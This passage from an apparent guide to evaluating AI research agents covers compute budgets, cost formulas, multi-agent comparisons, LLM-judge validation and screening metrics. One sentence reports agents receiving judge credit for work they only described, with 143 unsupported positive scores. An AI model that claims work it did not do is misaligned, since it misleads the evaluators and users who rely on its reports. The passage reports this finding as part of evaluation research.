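Agents can produce better results with a larger budget, so evaluators should report the budget each agent was given. A compute budget can limit output tokens, all tokens, tool calls, elapsed time or money. The choice matters because a system that uses little of one resource can use a lot of another.

Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, had teams of coding agents build a messaging app. These are the best results for five models (a sixth scored zero):

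| Model | Best score out of 100 | Minutes | Cost | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97 | 110 | $654 | 114 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 74 | $138 | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92 | 165 | $101 | 277 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 | 111 | $9 | 723 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 89 | 94 | $3 | 492 |

Only GPT-5.5 would have reached its best score within a limit of 100 million tokens, and only the two DeepSeek models would have reached theirs within a limit of $50.

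### What each limit favours

| Limit | Systems it favours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Those that read a lot and write little | Ignores the cost of reading |
| All tokens | Those that keep their working notes short | Counts a token from a cheap model the same as one from an expensive model |
| Tool calls | Those that get a lot from each call or think at length between calls | Treats a search for five results the same as a search for 1,000 |
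| Time | Fast models and agents that work in parallel | Depends on how busy the servers are |
| Money | Cheap models | Changes whenever a provider changes its prices |

Reading can account for nearly all of an agent's tokens. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. A limit on output tokens doesn't count that reading. A limit on all tokens counts it, but mostly penalises teams of agents for reading the same instructions several times. Time limits can penalise slow models. In Ren and colleagues' test, many first attempts by GLM-5.2, the slowest model, hit a 90-minute limit with parts of the app unfinished.

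Evaluators can only roughly convert one kind of limit into another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimated from its own runs that 250 turns on one coding benchmark used about 16 million tokens, and 3.3 hours on another used about 7.3 million. A slower model would use fewer tokens in the same time.

### Calculating the cost of a run

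A language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the model processes a total of 275,000 tokens over ten steps and 1,050,000 over twenty. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that a coding agent's cost grew nearly with the square of the number of calls. It recommends finding the most cost-effective run length and starting new runs instead of extending old ones. Starting new runs helps only if the user can tell which run succeeded.

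Providers reduce the cost of rereading with a cache, which stores text the model has already processed and makes it cheaper to reuse. Ren and colleagues therefore price four kinds of token separately. If N is the number of tokens of each kind, in millions, and p is the price per million, then

cost = p_new × N_new + p_write × N_write + p_read × N_read + p_out × N_out,

where "write" means input saved to the cache and "read" means input reused from it. Output includes any hidden reasoning that the provider charges for. Here is an invented run:

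| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Written to the cache | 100,000 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Read from the cache | 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Output | 20,000 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| Total | 1,220,000 | | $0.85 |

Pricing all the input as new input would give $2.60, three times the real cost. Yang and Shi calculated that the same mistake would have overstated the cost of one of their Gemini agents by 42%.

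The total should also include failed runs, retries and search fees, which were large in the DR Tulu 2 experiment. Evaluators should publish the number of tokens of each kind and the date of the prices, so that readers can recalculate the cost if prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, has fallen by 80% since its release.

### Accuracy and cost on one chart

Suppose a third agent, C, takes the same 100-question test as agents A and B from the first section:

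| Agent | Cost | Correct answers | Correct answers that the cited source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 80 | 76 |
| B | $50 | 80 | 48 |
| C | $300 | 90 | 82 |

On a chart with cost along the bottom and correct answers up the side, A lies directly to the right of B. B dominates A because it is equally accurate and costs less. B and C form the frontier, the set of best available trade-offs. A user could also send 40 questions chosen at random to B and the other 60 to C, which would cost $200 on average and produce about 86 correct answers, six more than A for the same money.

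If the vertical axis shows supported correct answers instead, no agent dominates another. The same mixture of B and C would produce about 68 such answers, eight fewer than A, so a user who needs reliable citations could reasonably choose A, even though it looks like a waste of money on the first chart.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, plotted accuracy against cost for nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's accuracy-cost frontier, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, partly because such a cheap model needs only a few correct answers to offer good value.

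Kapoor and colleagues also charted accuracy against tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens and for one when they counted dollars. On a web navigation test, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the harness differed, so either could explain the gap in cost. The leaderboard doesn't report time, because Kapoor and colleagues ran so many tasks at once that delays would not have been typical of ordinary use.

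### Does more compute raise the score?

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Their abstract says that the higher setting reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. When the conversation became too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. The model could also submit up to 999 answers.

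| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Limit in the study, tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
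| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores at the usual budgets clearly understated what the models could do on the first two benchmarks, although the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The small gains in coding are less surprising because the usual limits were already high and the study at most doubled them. On HealthBench, even 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a low limit may hide some of the progress between generations.

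None of these benchmarks tests web research, but *Argus* (2026) found a similar effect on BrowseComp. Accuracy rose steadily each time the search budget was multiplied, over a roughly hundredfold range, and reached 86.2% at the largest budget.

The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Kapoor and colleagues changed how much a model reasoned, while McFadyen and colleagues kept reasoning at a high setting and let the model work for longer. Unlike Kapoor and colleagues, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Under that rule, a larger budget can never lower the score. Success rates on most benchmarks were lower when they counted only the first or the last answer. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

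In half of the runs, the software also told the model whether each answer was right. The larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 8.3 without it. People who use research agents can rarely provide such feedback. They also care whether citations support the agent's claims, and in Onweller and colleagues' tests, that support fell as agents made more tool calls. Evaluators should therefore plot both accuracy and citation support against the budget.

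To check whether a limit is too low, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

If an agent scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61.5% with 10 million, its growth is 1.5/log₁₀(2), or about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. By one standard, growth below one point is weak. At 5 points, the agent would probably do better with a higher limit.

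### One agent or several on the same budget?

In the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, the agent with sub-agents was more accurate than the one working alone, but it also did far more work. To find out whether dividing the work helps in itself, researchers have to give both systems the same budget, and they have done this in different ways:

| Study | What was equal | How coordination counted | Result for teams |
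|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | Maximum number of turns | It used turns from the shared maximum | From 81% better to 70% worse than one agent |
| Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* | Maximum number of reasoning tokens | Planning and combining answers were kept nearly free where possible | No better than one agent, except at the smallest budget |
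| Yang and Shi | Output tokens, with a limit enforced on each task | Every call by every agent used the same allowance | Worse in 12 of 13 comparisons and level in one |

Kim and colleagues tested one agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Teams did best on financial analysis, where agents could research different aspects at the same time. A team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for one agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best kind of team scored 34.7% and one agent 31.8%, while agents that never exchanged messages did much worse. Every kind of team did worse than one agent on a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. Teams also tended not to help when a single agent already scored above about 45%.

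Systems given the same limit may not use the same amount of it. Yang and Shi point out that in that study, teams with a coordinator took an average of 27.7 turns, while single agents took 7.2. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra work.

Tran and Kiela limited reasoning tokens and divided them among the members of each team. With 1,000 tokens, one agent averaged 41.8% on questions that combine several facts, and the best of five team designs averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. They explain this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything a single agent can see and M is a message based only on C, then

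I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

This argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it sees. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team of agents working in sequence did better than a single agent. Their agents also had no search tools. In real research, sub-agents can find documents that a single agent would not have had time to read, so their messages can contain new information.

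Tran and Kiela also found that a limit sent to a provider may not control how much the model reasons. With the same requested budget, a single Gemini agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit, while a team of agents produced more because it made several calls. Evaluators should report each system's actual usage along with its limit.

Yang and Shi used the strictest rule for counting coordination toward the limit. They tested a team of three agents, a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser, on simulated customer service, and counted everything the three wrote, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other. The limit was four times what a single agent used in a typical high-use run. The team's success rate was on average 28 points lower than the single agent's, and runs that reached the limit accounted for about three-quarters of the difference. Yang and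 Shi then removed the limit in the three comparisons where the single agent scored lowest. The team matched the single agent in two and still scored lower in the third, using 2.6 to 5.5 times as many tokens.

They also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each step as the team did. In one comparison, the single agent succeeded on 36% of tasks and the team on 12%, although both used similar numbers of tokens. The team's design was partly responsible for the gap, so a better-designed team might have lost by less. The coordinator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's instructions exactly as written.

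*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) offers a theory of when a team of agents outperforms a single agent with the same total budget. Suppose a single agent's advantage over guessing is proportional to its budget raised to the power β. If β is 0.5, an agent with a quarter of the budget has half the advantage. Four such agents outperform one agent with the whole budget only if working together more than doubles that advantage. Lost information, limited room for messages and shared mistakes all make this harder. Liu, Kong and Pei tested the theory only in simulations.

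These studies justify using a team of research agents when a question divides into parts that agents can investigate separately, but give little reason to expect much from a team when each search depends on the last.

### Maximum ability or value for money?

To find out whether an agent can do something at all, for example to judge a safety risk, evaluators should set a high limit, raise it until the score stops improving, and allow repeated attempts. The result is still only a lower bound on what the agent can do, because it might do better with a better harness.

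If an evaluation is meant to show buyers what an agent will deliver for a given price, the evaluator should fix the price and waiting time in advance, use the settings customers get, and grade one final answer. The test should include feedback about correctness only if the customer would have it too. If the product shows the agent how much money is left, the test should do the same. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research, shows the agent its remaining budget so that deciding how to spend it becomes part of the task.

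The two approaches can give very different scores. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget for Humanity's Last Exam across ten separate attempts instead of one long one, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. The higher score is some evidence of what the models can do, but a user would still have to work out which of the ten answers was right.

Matching the cost per task also allows comparisons with commercial products that don't disclose their token use. *Caesar* (2026) limited its agent to 250 steps to match Gemini Deep Research's estimated cost of $5 per task. Its agent scored 26.2 and Google's scored 24.4, but the fairness of the comparison depends on how accurate the $5 estimate is.

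Buyers need a separate budget for comparing agents. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) distinguishes this evaluation budget from the deployment cap, which is the most the chosen agent may cost in use. A firm might spend $2,000 comparing agents and still refuse to pay more than $1 per question afterwards.

Whatever the purpose of the limit, evaluators should report how many runs ended because they reached it. In Yang and Shi's 13 comparisons, between 15% and 68% of the team's runs ended this way. A reader who saw only the success rates might blame all those failures on poor reasoning.

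### The cost of grading and checking

According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in model fees. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on their most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

Published totals often leave out part of the grading. McFadyen and colleagues exclude the LLM judge's tokens from their budgets, and Yang and Shi's total of about $516 omits a final round of judging. It makes sense to keep grading out of the agent's budget, since customers don't pay for it, but evaluators should report it separately. If an agent uses a judge to choose between its own drafts, that judge is part of the agent, and its tokens count toward the agent's budget.

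People can cost far more than models. Suppose an evaluator runs three agents five times on each of 100 tasks:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 1,500 runs at $1 | $1,500 |
| Automatic grading | 1,500 reports at $0.20 | $300 |
| Human checking of one report in ten | 150 reports at 30 minutes each, $60 an hour | $4,500 |

Human checking makes up 71% of the bill, although people read only a tenth of the reports. (The next section covers how much they need to check and what grading cost in *DRBench Pro*.)

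Customers also bear the cost of checking, usually by doing it themselves. If their time is valued at the same $60 an hour, a $2 report that takes an hour to check costs $62 in total, while a $10 report with precise citations that takes half an hour to check costs $40.

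## When can automatic graders be trusted, and what must people check?

Evaluators use LLM judges mainly because people cost much more. Grading 2,304 reports for *DRBench Pro* cost $629 in model fees, or about 27 cents a report. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts an average of $31 an hour. The experts took about 90 minutes to mark three reports on four measures, or about $15.50 a report. To check whether an LLM judge can replace experts, evaluators have people mark a sample of the same items and compare the two sets of marks.

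### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest comparison is the percentage of items on which the judge and the person agree, but this can mislead when most items pass. Suppose each of them marks 200 rubric items and passes 80%:

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 170 items, or 85%. But two graders who each passed 80% of items at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

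κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a person passes 80% of the items, a judge that passes every item will agree with them 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0. If both graders passed half of the items, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, but the same agreement can give a different kappa when the pass rates change. Kappas from tests with different pass rates therefore aren't directly comparable.

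Here the judge passed 15 of the 40 items that the person failed, or 38%. Neither of the earlier figures measures this miss rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that most studies of LLM judges test whether a judge ranks answers as a person would, not what it overlooks.

### Planting one error at a time

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in trajectories and reports from strong research agents to test what judges overlook. They had a language model alter one step or passage in each and leave the rest unchanged. Their benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each with an original and an altered version.

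| Where the error is | Pairs | Examples of planted errors | Best judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | Repeating an earlier search, leaving out evidence, inventing a finding | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | Choosing the wrong tool, dropping a condition from a search, citing the wrong source | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | Stating a false fact, drifting off the topic, contradicting an earlier point | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

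In one report, "selenate" became "selenite", a different compound. In another, two citation numbers changed places. In a trajectory about dark matter, the agent next searched for an experiment it had already covered instead of a new one.

Two people with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked every pair and confirmed that the altered version contained the intended fault, the original didn't, and the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The originals may contain other errors, but both versions share them.

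Fourteen judges scored the two versions separately. A judge was counted as right only if it gave the original a higher score. Ties counted as misses, so accuracy can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Suppose a judge scores the original higher in 48 of 100 pairs, the altered version higher in 12, and both the same in 40. Its accuracy is 48%, but if it had to choose a version and guessed on ties, it would be right 68% of the time. A judge that gave everything the same score would get 0%, which is what Qwen3-32B got on reasoning errors.

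An accuracy below 50% therefore means that in more than half of the pairs, the judge didn't give the faulty work a lower score. It doesn't mean that the judge prefers faulty work. Some of the faults were small, such as "admit" for "admits", and a sensible grader might not lower a long report's mark for that. The results are harder to excuse for claims with the wrong source or no source in the trajectory, where the best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was right on 51.9%. Newer models may catch more faults.

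Judges did better when they scored only the affected step or passage. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning errors and from 38.0% to 55.3% on report errors. In ordinary use nobody knows which step is faulty, so the judge would have to score all of them, which would cost more and create more chances for false alarms. Scoring the whole trajectory or report worked better for faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic.

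A judge's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured both on a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply seemed to detect 34–76% of four types of fault. But these faults didn't change the reply, so the judge couldn't have seen them, and it flagged the fault-free versions just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 fault-free runs. However, steps at a support desk are easier to verify than steps in open-ended research.

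### Where judges match experts

Judges do much better on rubric items. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, had three language models and three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, answer yes-or-no rubric items about financial reports. There were 4,052 answers to compare:

| Pair of graders | Average agreement | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts | 81.1% | 0.62 |
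| A model and an analyst | 84.8% | 0.69 |

A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other because it is more consistent. Suppose each item has one answer that analysts tend to give, and each analyst independently gives it 90% of the time. Two analysts then agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of items. A model that gives that answer 94% of the time agrees with each analyst on 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1, or 85%. The model can reach this higher figure without being more accurate than the analysts, and if it makes the same mistakes they do, comparing their answers won't reveal them.

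Luan and colleagues then used the three models to select rubric items, without human help, from 14,450 that models had written. They kept an item only if all three judges agreed on it for each of ten reports and it separated at least one report from the others. About 2,600 items (18%) met both conditions. They call these "gold" rubrics, by which they mean reproducible and informative, not necessarily correct. The selection may also favour items that are easy to mark. When a judge marked the same items three times, its answers changed on 10% of the items about insight and 7% of those about following instructions.

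*DRBench Pro* provides similar evidence using narrower rubric items. It has 144 research tasks based on Wikipedia and 44,102 rubric items, each about a single relationship. For example, a report on the history of a type of video game meets one item if it states that Ken Arnold wrote the first version of a certain software library. The scores measure how many directions a report covers (breadth) and how far it follows each one (depth). Claude Opus 5 led 16 agents with 57.0% overall, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%.

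People marked 3,695 of these items across 12 reports, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of 0.893 against their marks. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and failures, so a judge can't do well by passing everything. In the 200-item example, the F1 scores are 0.91 for passes and 0.63 for failures, and macro-F1 is 0.77. When markers could also choose "partially satisfied", Gemini's macro-F1 fell to 0.806 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 0.865 to 0.630. Sharma and colleagues had also found that judges agree with people more when grading on two levels than on three.

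### Why the results differ

A rubric item specifies what the judge should look for, and the answer is usually in the report. In REFLECT, the judge had no such pointer to the fault. To notice the selenite error, a judge has to know or look up which compound the evidence concerns. If a rubric checked only whether the report discusses selenium fertiliser, the judge and a person would each pass both versions, so they would agree perfectly and still miss the error.

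An overall score can also hide a single fault. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with experts on documents averaging more than 9,000 tokens. The best combination of model and instructions matched the experts on 67% of decisions. In one case, a chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of its molecules was uncertain. The report covered software and general methods at length but gave the orientation problem only a few sentences. The LLM judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. Rubrics raised the judges' average accuracy on reports from *DeepResearch Bench* from 55% to 71%, but lowered it on medical reviews.

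Judges can also give an agent credit for work it only described. *OmniStepBench* (2026) used a second judge to audit suspicious positive scores and found 143 that the record of the run didn't support.

A validated automatic grader is a reasonable choice for checking whether a report contains a specified fact. To check whether a claim is supported, it needs access to the sources. A high overall score is weak evidence that a report has no serious errors. People should spend most of their time looking for errors the rubric doesn't cover.

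### Near experts and deep experts

Which people should do this depends on what the evaluation is for. Hwang and colleagues studied a benchmark of reports on computer science questions, using five experts. When two experts compared the same pair of reports, they reached the same verdict 55.0% of the time. The judge's overall score agreed with an expert's preference 51.6% of the time, almost as often. (A verdict could be a tie, so random choices would agree less than half the time.)

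The researchers then varied how well the experts knew the subject. Near experts chose existing questions in or close to their field, while deep experts wrote their own questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. These are the rates at which the judge agreed with each group:

| What the expert judged | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which report is better overall | 65.0% | 57.3% |
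| Whether the paragraphs are relevant | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Whether the report covers the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether the citations fully support the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. The evidence is weak because the two results are based on 60 and 75 comparisons, so an eight-point gap could easily be chance. The two groups also answered different questions, and one of the research systems changed between the tests.

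A follow-up gives another reason for caution. Near experts and deep experts reviewed cases where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance. Both groups stood by their own answers about equally often, but near experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts were more likely to call the disagreement a matter of opinion.

Near experts are suitable graders for predicting whether a report will satisfy a typical professional reader, and may be better at this than specialists. Finding technical errors or missing work requires specialists, preferably marking reports on questions they wrote. Higher agreement with the judge is a poor reason to hire near experts, since they may agree because they defer to the judge or share its gaps in knowledge.

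Evaluators also have to ask human graders about the specific quality they want to validate. Near experts agreed with the judge's coverage scores 25% of the time when they only chose the better report, and 58% of the time when they rated coverage directly.

### Specialists miss planted errors too

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists in fields such as public health and control theory could check claims in reports that answered their own questions. Each specialist had published on the subject. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew their pay depended on them, but they got only 60.8% of them right.

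This result makes the REFLECT scores look less bad. The people who checked REFLECT's pairs saw both versions side by side with the change highlighted, so we can't tell from their work how many of the errors an unaided person would have found.

In the second part of the *DeepFact* study, an AI agent checked the same claims and submitted evidence wherever it disagreed with the specialist's label. The specialist then decided who was right. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%. Huang and colleagues argue that experts are much more reliable when they audit a dispute than when they label claims alone. But some of the improvement may have come from the agents, because a specialist who accepted every proposal from an accurate agent would also improve.

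### Do reviewers defer to AI output?

Even professionals can defer heavily to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones when the suggestions were wrong.

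The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Checking a citation in a long report takes a lot of work, so people reviewing an automatic grader's output may also leave errors uncorrected.

The appearance of evidence can sway readers too. In *Search Arena* (2025), users voting on answers from models with web search preferred answers with more citations. Citations that supported the claim and irrelevant citations had almost the same effect on votes (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people comparing answers to research questions preferred fewer and more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations didn't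 match the reference list. Those people may have been more used to reading academic sources.

People don't always defer to AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance on it and four that didn't. Over-reliance was much weaker, or absent, when specialists did tasks like those in their own jobs, and strongest among online workers with no stake in the result. But expertise doesn't fully protect against it, as the radiologists show.

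Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the AI judge's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on the AI. Showing reviewers the judge's explanation is less dependable, because explanations that are hard to check can make people rely on an AI more.

Reviewers can also be biased against AI. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. They picked the AI's passage 55% of the time without labels, 48% with correct labels and 62% when the labels were swapped. Evaluators therefore need to hide both the report's author and the automatic grader's verdict from reviewers.

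### A procedure for human checking

A sound validation has five steps:

1. Recruit graders with the expertise the marks require, and let them practise on items outside the sample.
2. Hide the name of the agent, the judge's marks and the other graders' marks. Put all reports in the same format, but check that this doesn't damage any of them. Hwang and colleagues suspect that their reformatting made one system's reports look worse.
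3. Have two people mark each item independently. Mix in some items with known answers, as in *DeepFact*, to measure how often the graders themselves miss errors.
4. Calculate kappa before the graders discuss anything, then have a third person settle the disagreements by consulting the relevant passages. *DRBench Pro* followed this procedure, and its graders had a kappa of 0.841.
5. Compare the settled marks with the judge's, separately for each agent and type of item. Report how many good items the judge rejected and how many bad ones it accepted.

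Graders can rarely check everything, so they should concentrate on claims where an error would do the most harm. For *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues selected 40 claims from each report by importance and risk. Evaluators must record each claim's chance of selection to estimate the overall error rate from such a sample. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 high-risk claims, such as drug doses, and 900 ordinary ones. Graders check half of the high-risk claims and find 10 errors, then check a tenth of the ordinary claims and find 9. The estimated total is 10 × 2 + 9 × 10, or 110 errors, 11% of all claims. Dividing the 19 errors found by the 140 claims checked would overstate the rate at 13.6%.

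The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a random sample of n items, with a share p passing, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The budget at the end of the previous section covers human checks of 150 reports, 50 for each of three agents. If 80% of an agent's reports pass, a sample of 50 gives a margin of error of plus or minus 11 points. That is enough to detect a badly faulty judge but not to distinguish agents whose pass rates differ by five points. Claims in the same report often share an error, so checking a few claims in each of many reports is more informative than checking every claim in a few reports.

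### Correcting the judge's score

Once people have measured a judge's errors, evaluators can correct its scores. If m is the pass rate the judge reports, t the share of good items it passes and f the share of bad items it passes, then

true pass rate = (m − f) / (t − f).

In the section on citations, a judge that passed 70% of good citations and 5% of bad ones rated 47% of all citations as supported. Correcting for those pass rates gives (0.47 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 65%, which was the true share of supported citations.

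*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these error rates can depend on the trajectories the judge reads, so evaluators can't assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another. Suppose a second agent writes more persuasively, and the judge still passes 70% of its good citations but passes 25% of its bad ones instead of 5%. If half of its citations are good, the judge reports 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 47%, the same as before. Correcting with the first agent's error rates would give 65%, although the true figure is 50%. People therefore need to check a random sample from every agent in the comparison, and check again when a developer releases a new version.

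### Human baselines

Even an accurate score must be compared with a human baseline to show whether an agent is better than the person it might replace. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, the test conditions and any differences from the AI's test. Evaluators of research agents need the same details for a baseline from any profession, including the lawyers' baseline in one of the legal research tests covered later.

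The person and the agent should have the same instructions, documents, search tools and time limit. The same graders should then mark both sets of reports in mixed order, without knowing which are human. (Blind readers rated data stories in this way in research covered in the section on investigative work.)

Giving agents and people equal time favors agents, which read much faster, and professionals rarely work to a 30-minute limit. Evaluators can add a second baseline in which people take as long as the job normally requires. If an agent scores 65% in half an hour, and an analyst scores 50% in the same time and 85% in two days, the agent is the better choice for a quick briefing and the analyst for a report that has to be right.

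## What have tests on systematic reviews shown?

A systematic review tries to find every study that bears on a question, using rules set in advance, and then combines the results. A review that pools the results statistically includes a meta-analysis. Reviews inform medical guidelines and government policy, but they take a long time. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, with a team of five. Published reviews give evaluators a ready-made human baseline, since experts have already listed the studies that belong in them.

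The work is a chain of six stages:

| Stage | What reviewers do | Most damaging error |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Fix the question and the rules for which studies count | Rules so vague that two people would include different studies |
| Search | Query databases for candidate records | Missing a relevant study, because later stages don't look for it |
| Screening | Exclude ineligible records, first by title and abstract, then by full text | Excluding a relevant study |
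| Data extraction | Copy each study's results and details | Recording a number with the wrong meaning |
| Appraisal of bias | Judge how far each study's design could distort its result | Rating a flawed study as sound |
| Synthesis | Pool or summarise the results | Combining studies that aren't comparable |

An irrelevant record that passes the first screening wastes some reading time. A relevant record that fails it is usually gone for good.

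### Why accuracy misleads in screening

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant records that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it excludes. Suppose a search returns 2,000 records, of which 40 are relevant. A program that excludes every record classifies 1,960 correctly, so its accuracy is 98%, but it finds none of the relevant ones. A program with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity keeps 38 relevant records and 392 irrelevant ones. Reviewers then check 430 records instead of 2,000 and miss two relevant ones, but the program's accuracy is only 80%.

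Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, therefore put lost evidence first, which is 1 minus sensitivity. They reanalysed a test in which nine language models screened records for 24 reviews in software engineering. One review had 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant:

| Model | Accuracy | Lost evidence | Records left to check | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 63.3% | 402 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
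| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 43.9% | 620 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 5.8% | 2,228 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 1.9% | 8,103 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The most accurate model lost nearly two-thirds of the relevant studies. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely the screener's decisions match the right ones, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. It treats a lost study and an unnecessary record as equally bad, so Madeyski and colleagues add a weight, w. If TP is the number of relevant records kept, FN relevant records lost, FP irrelevant records kept and TN irrelevant records excluded, then

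weighted MCC = w(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(wTP + FP)(wTP + wFN)(TN + FP)(TN + wFN)].

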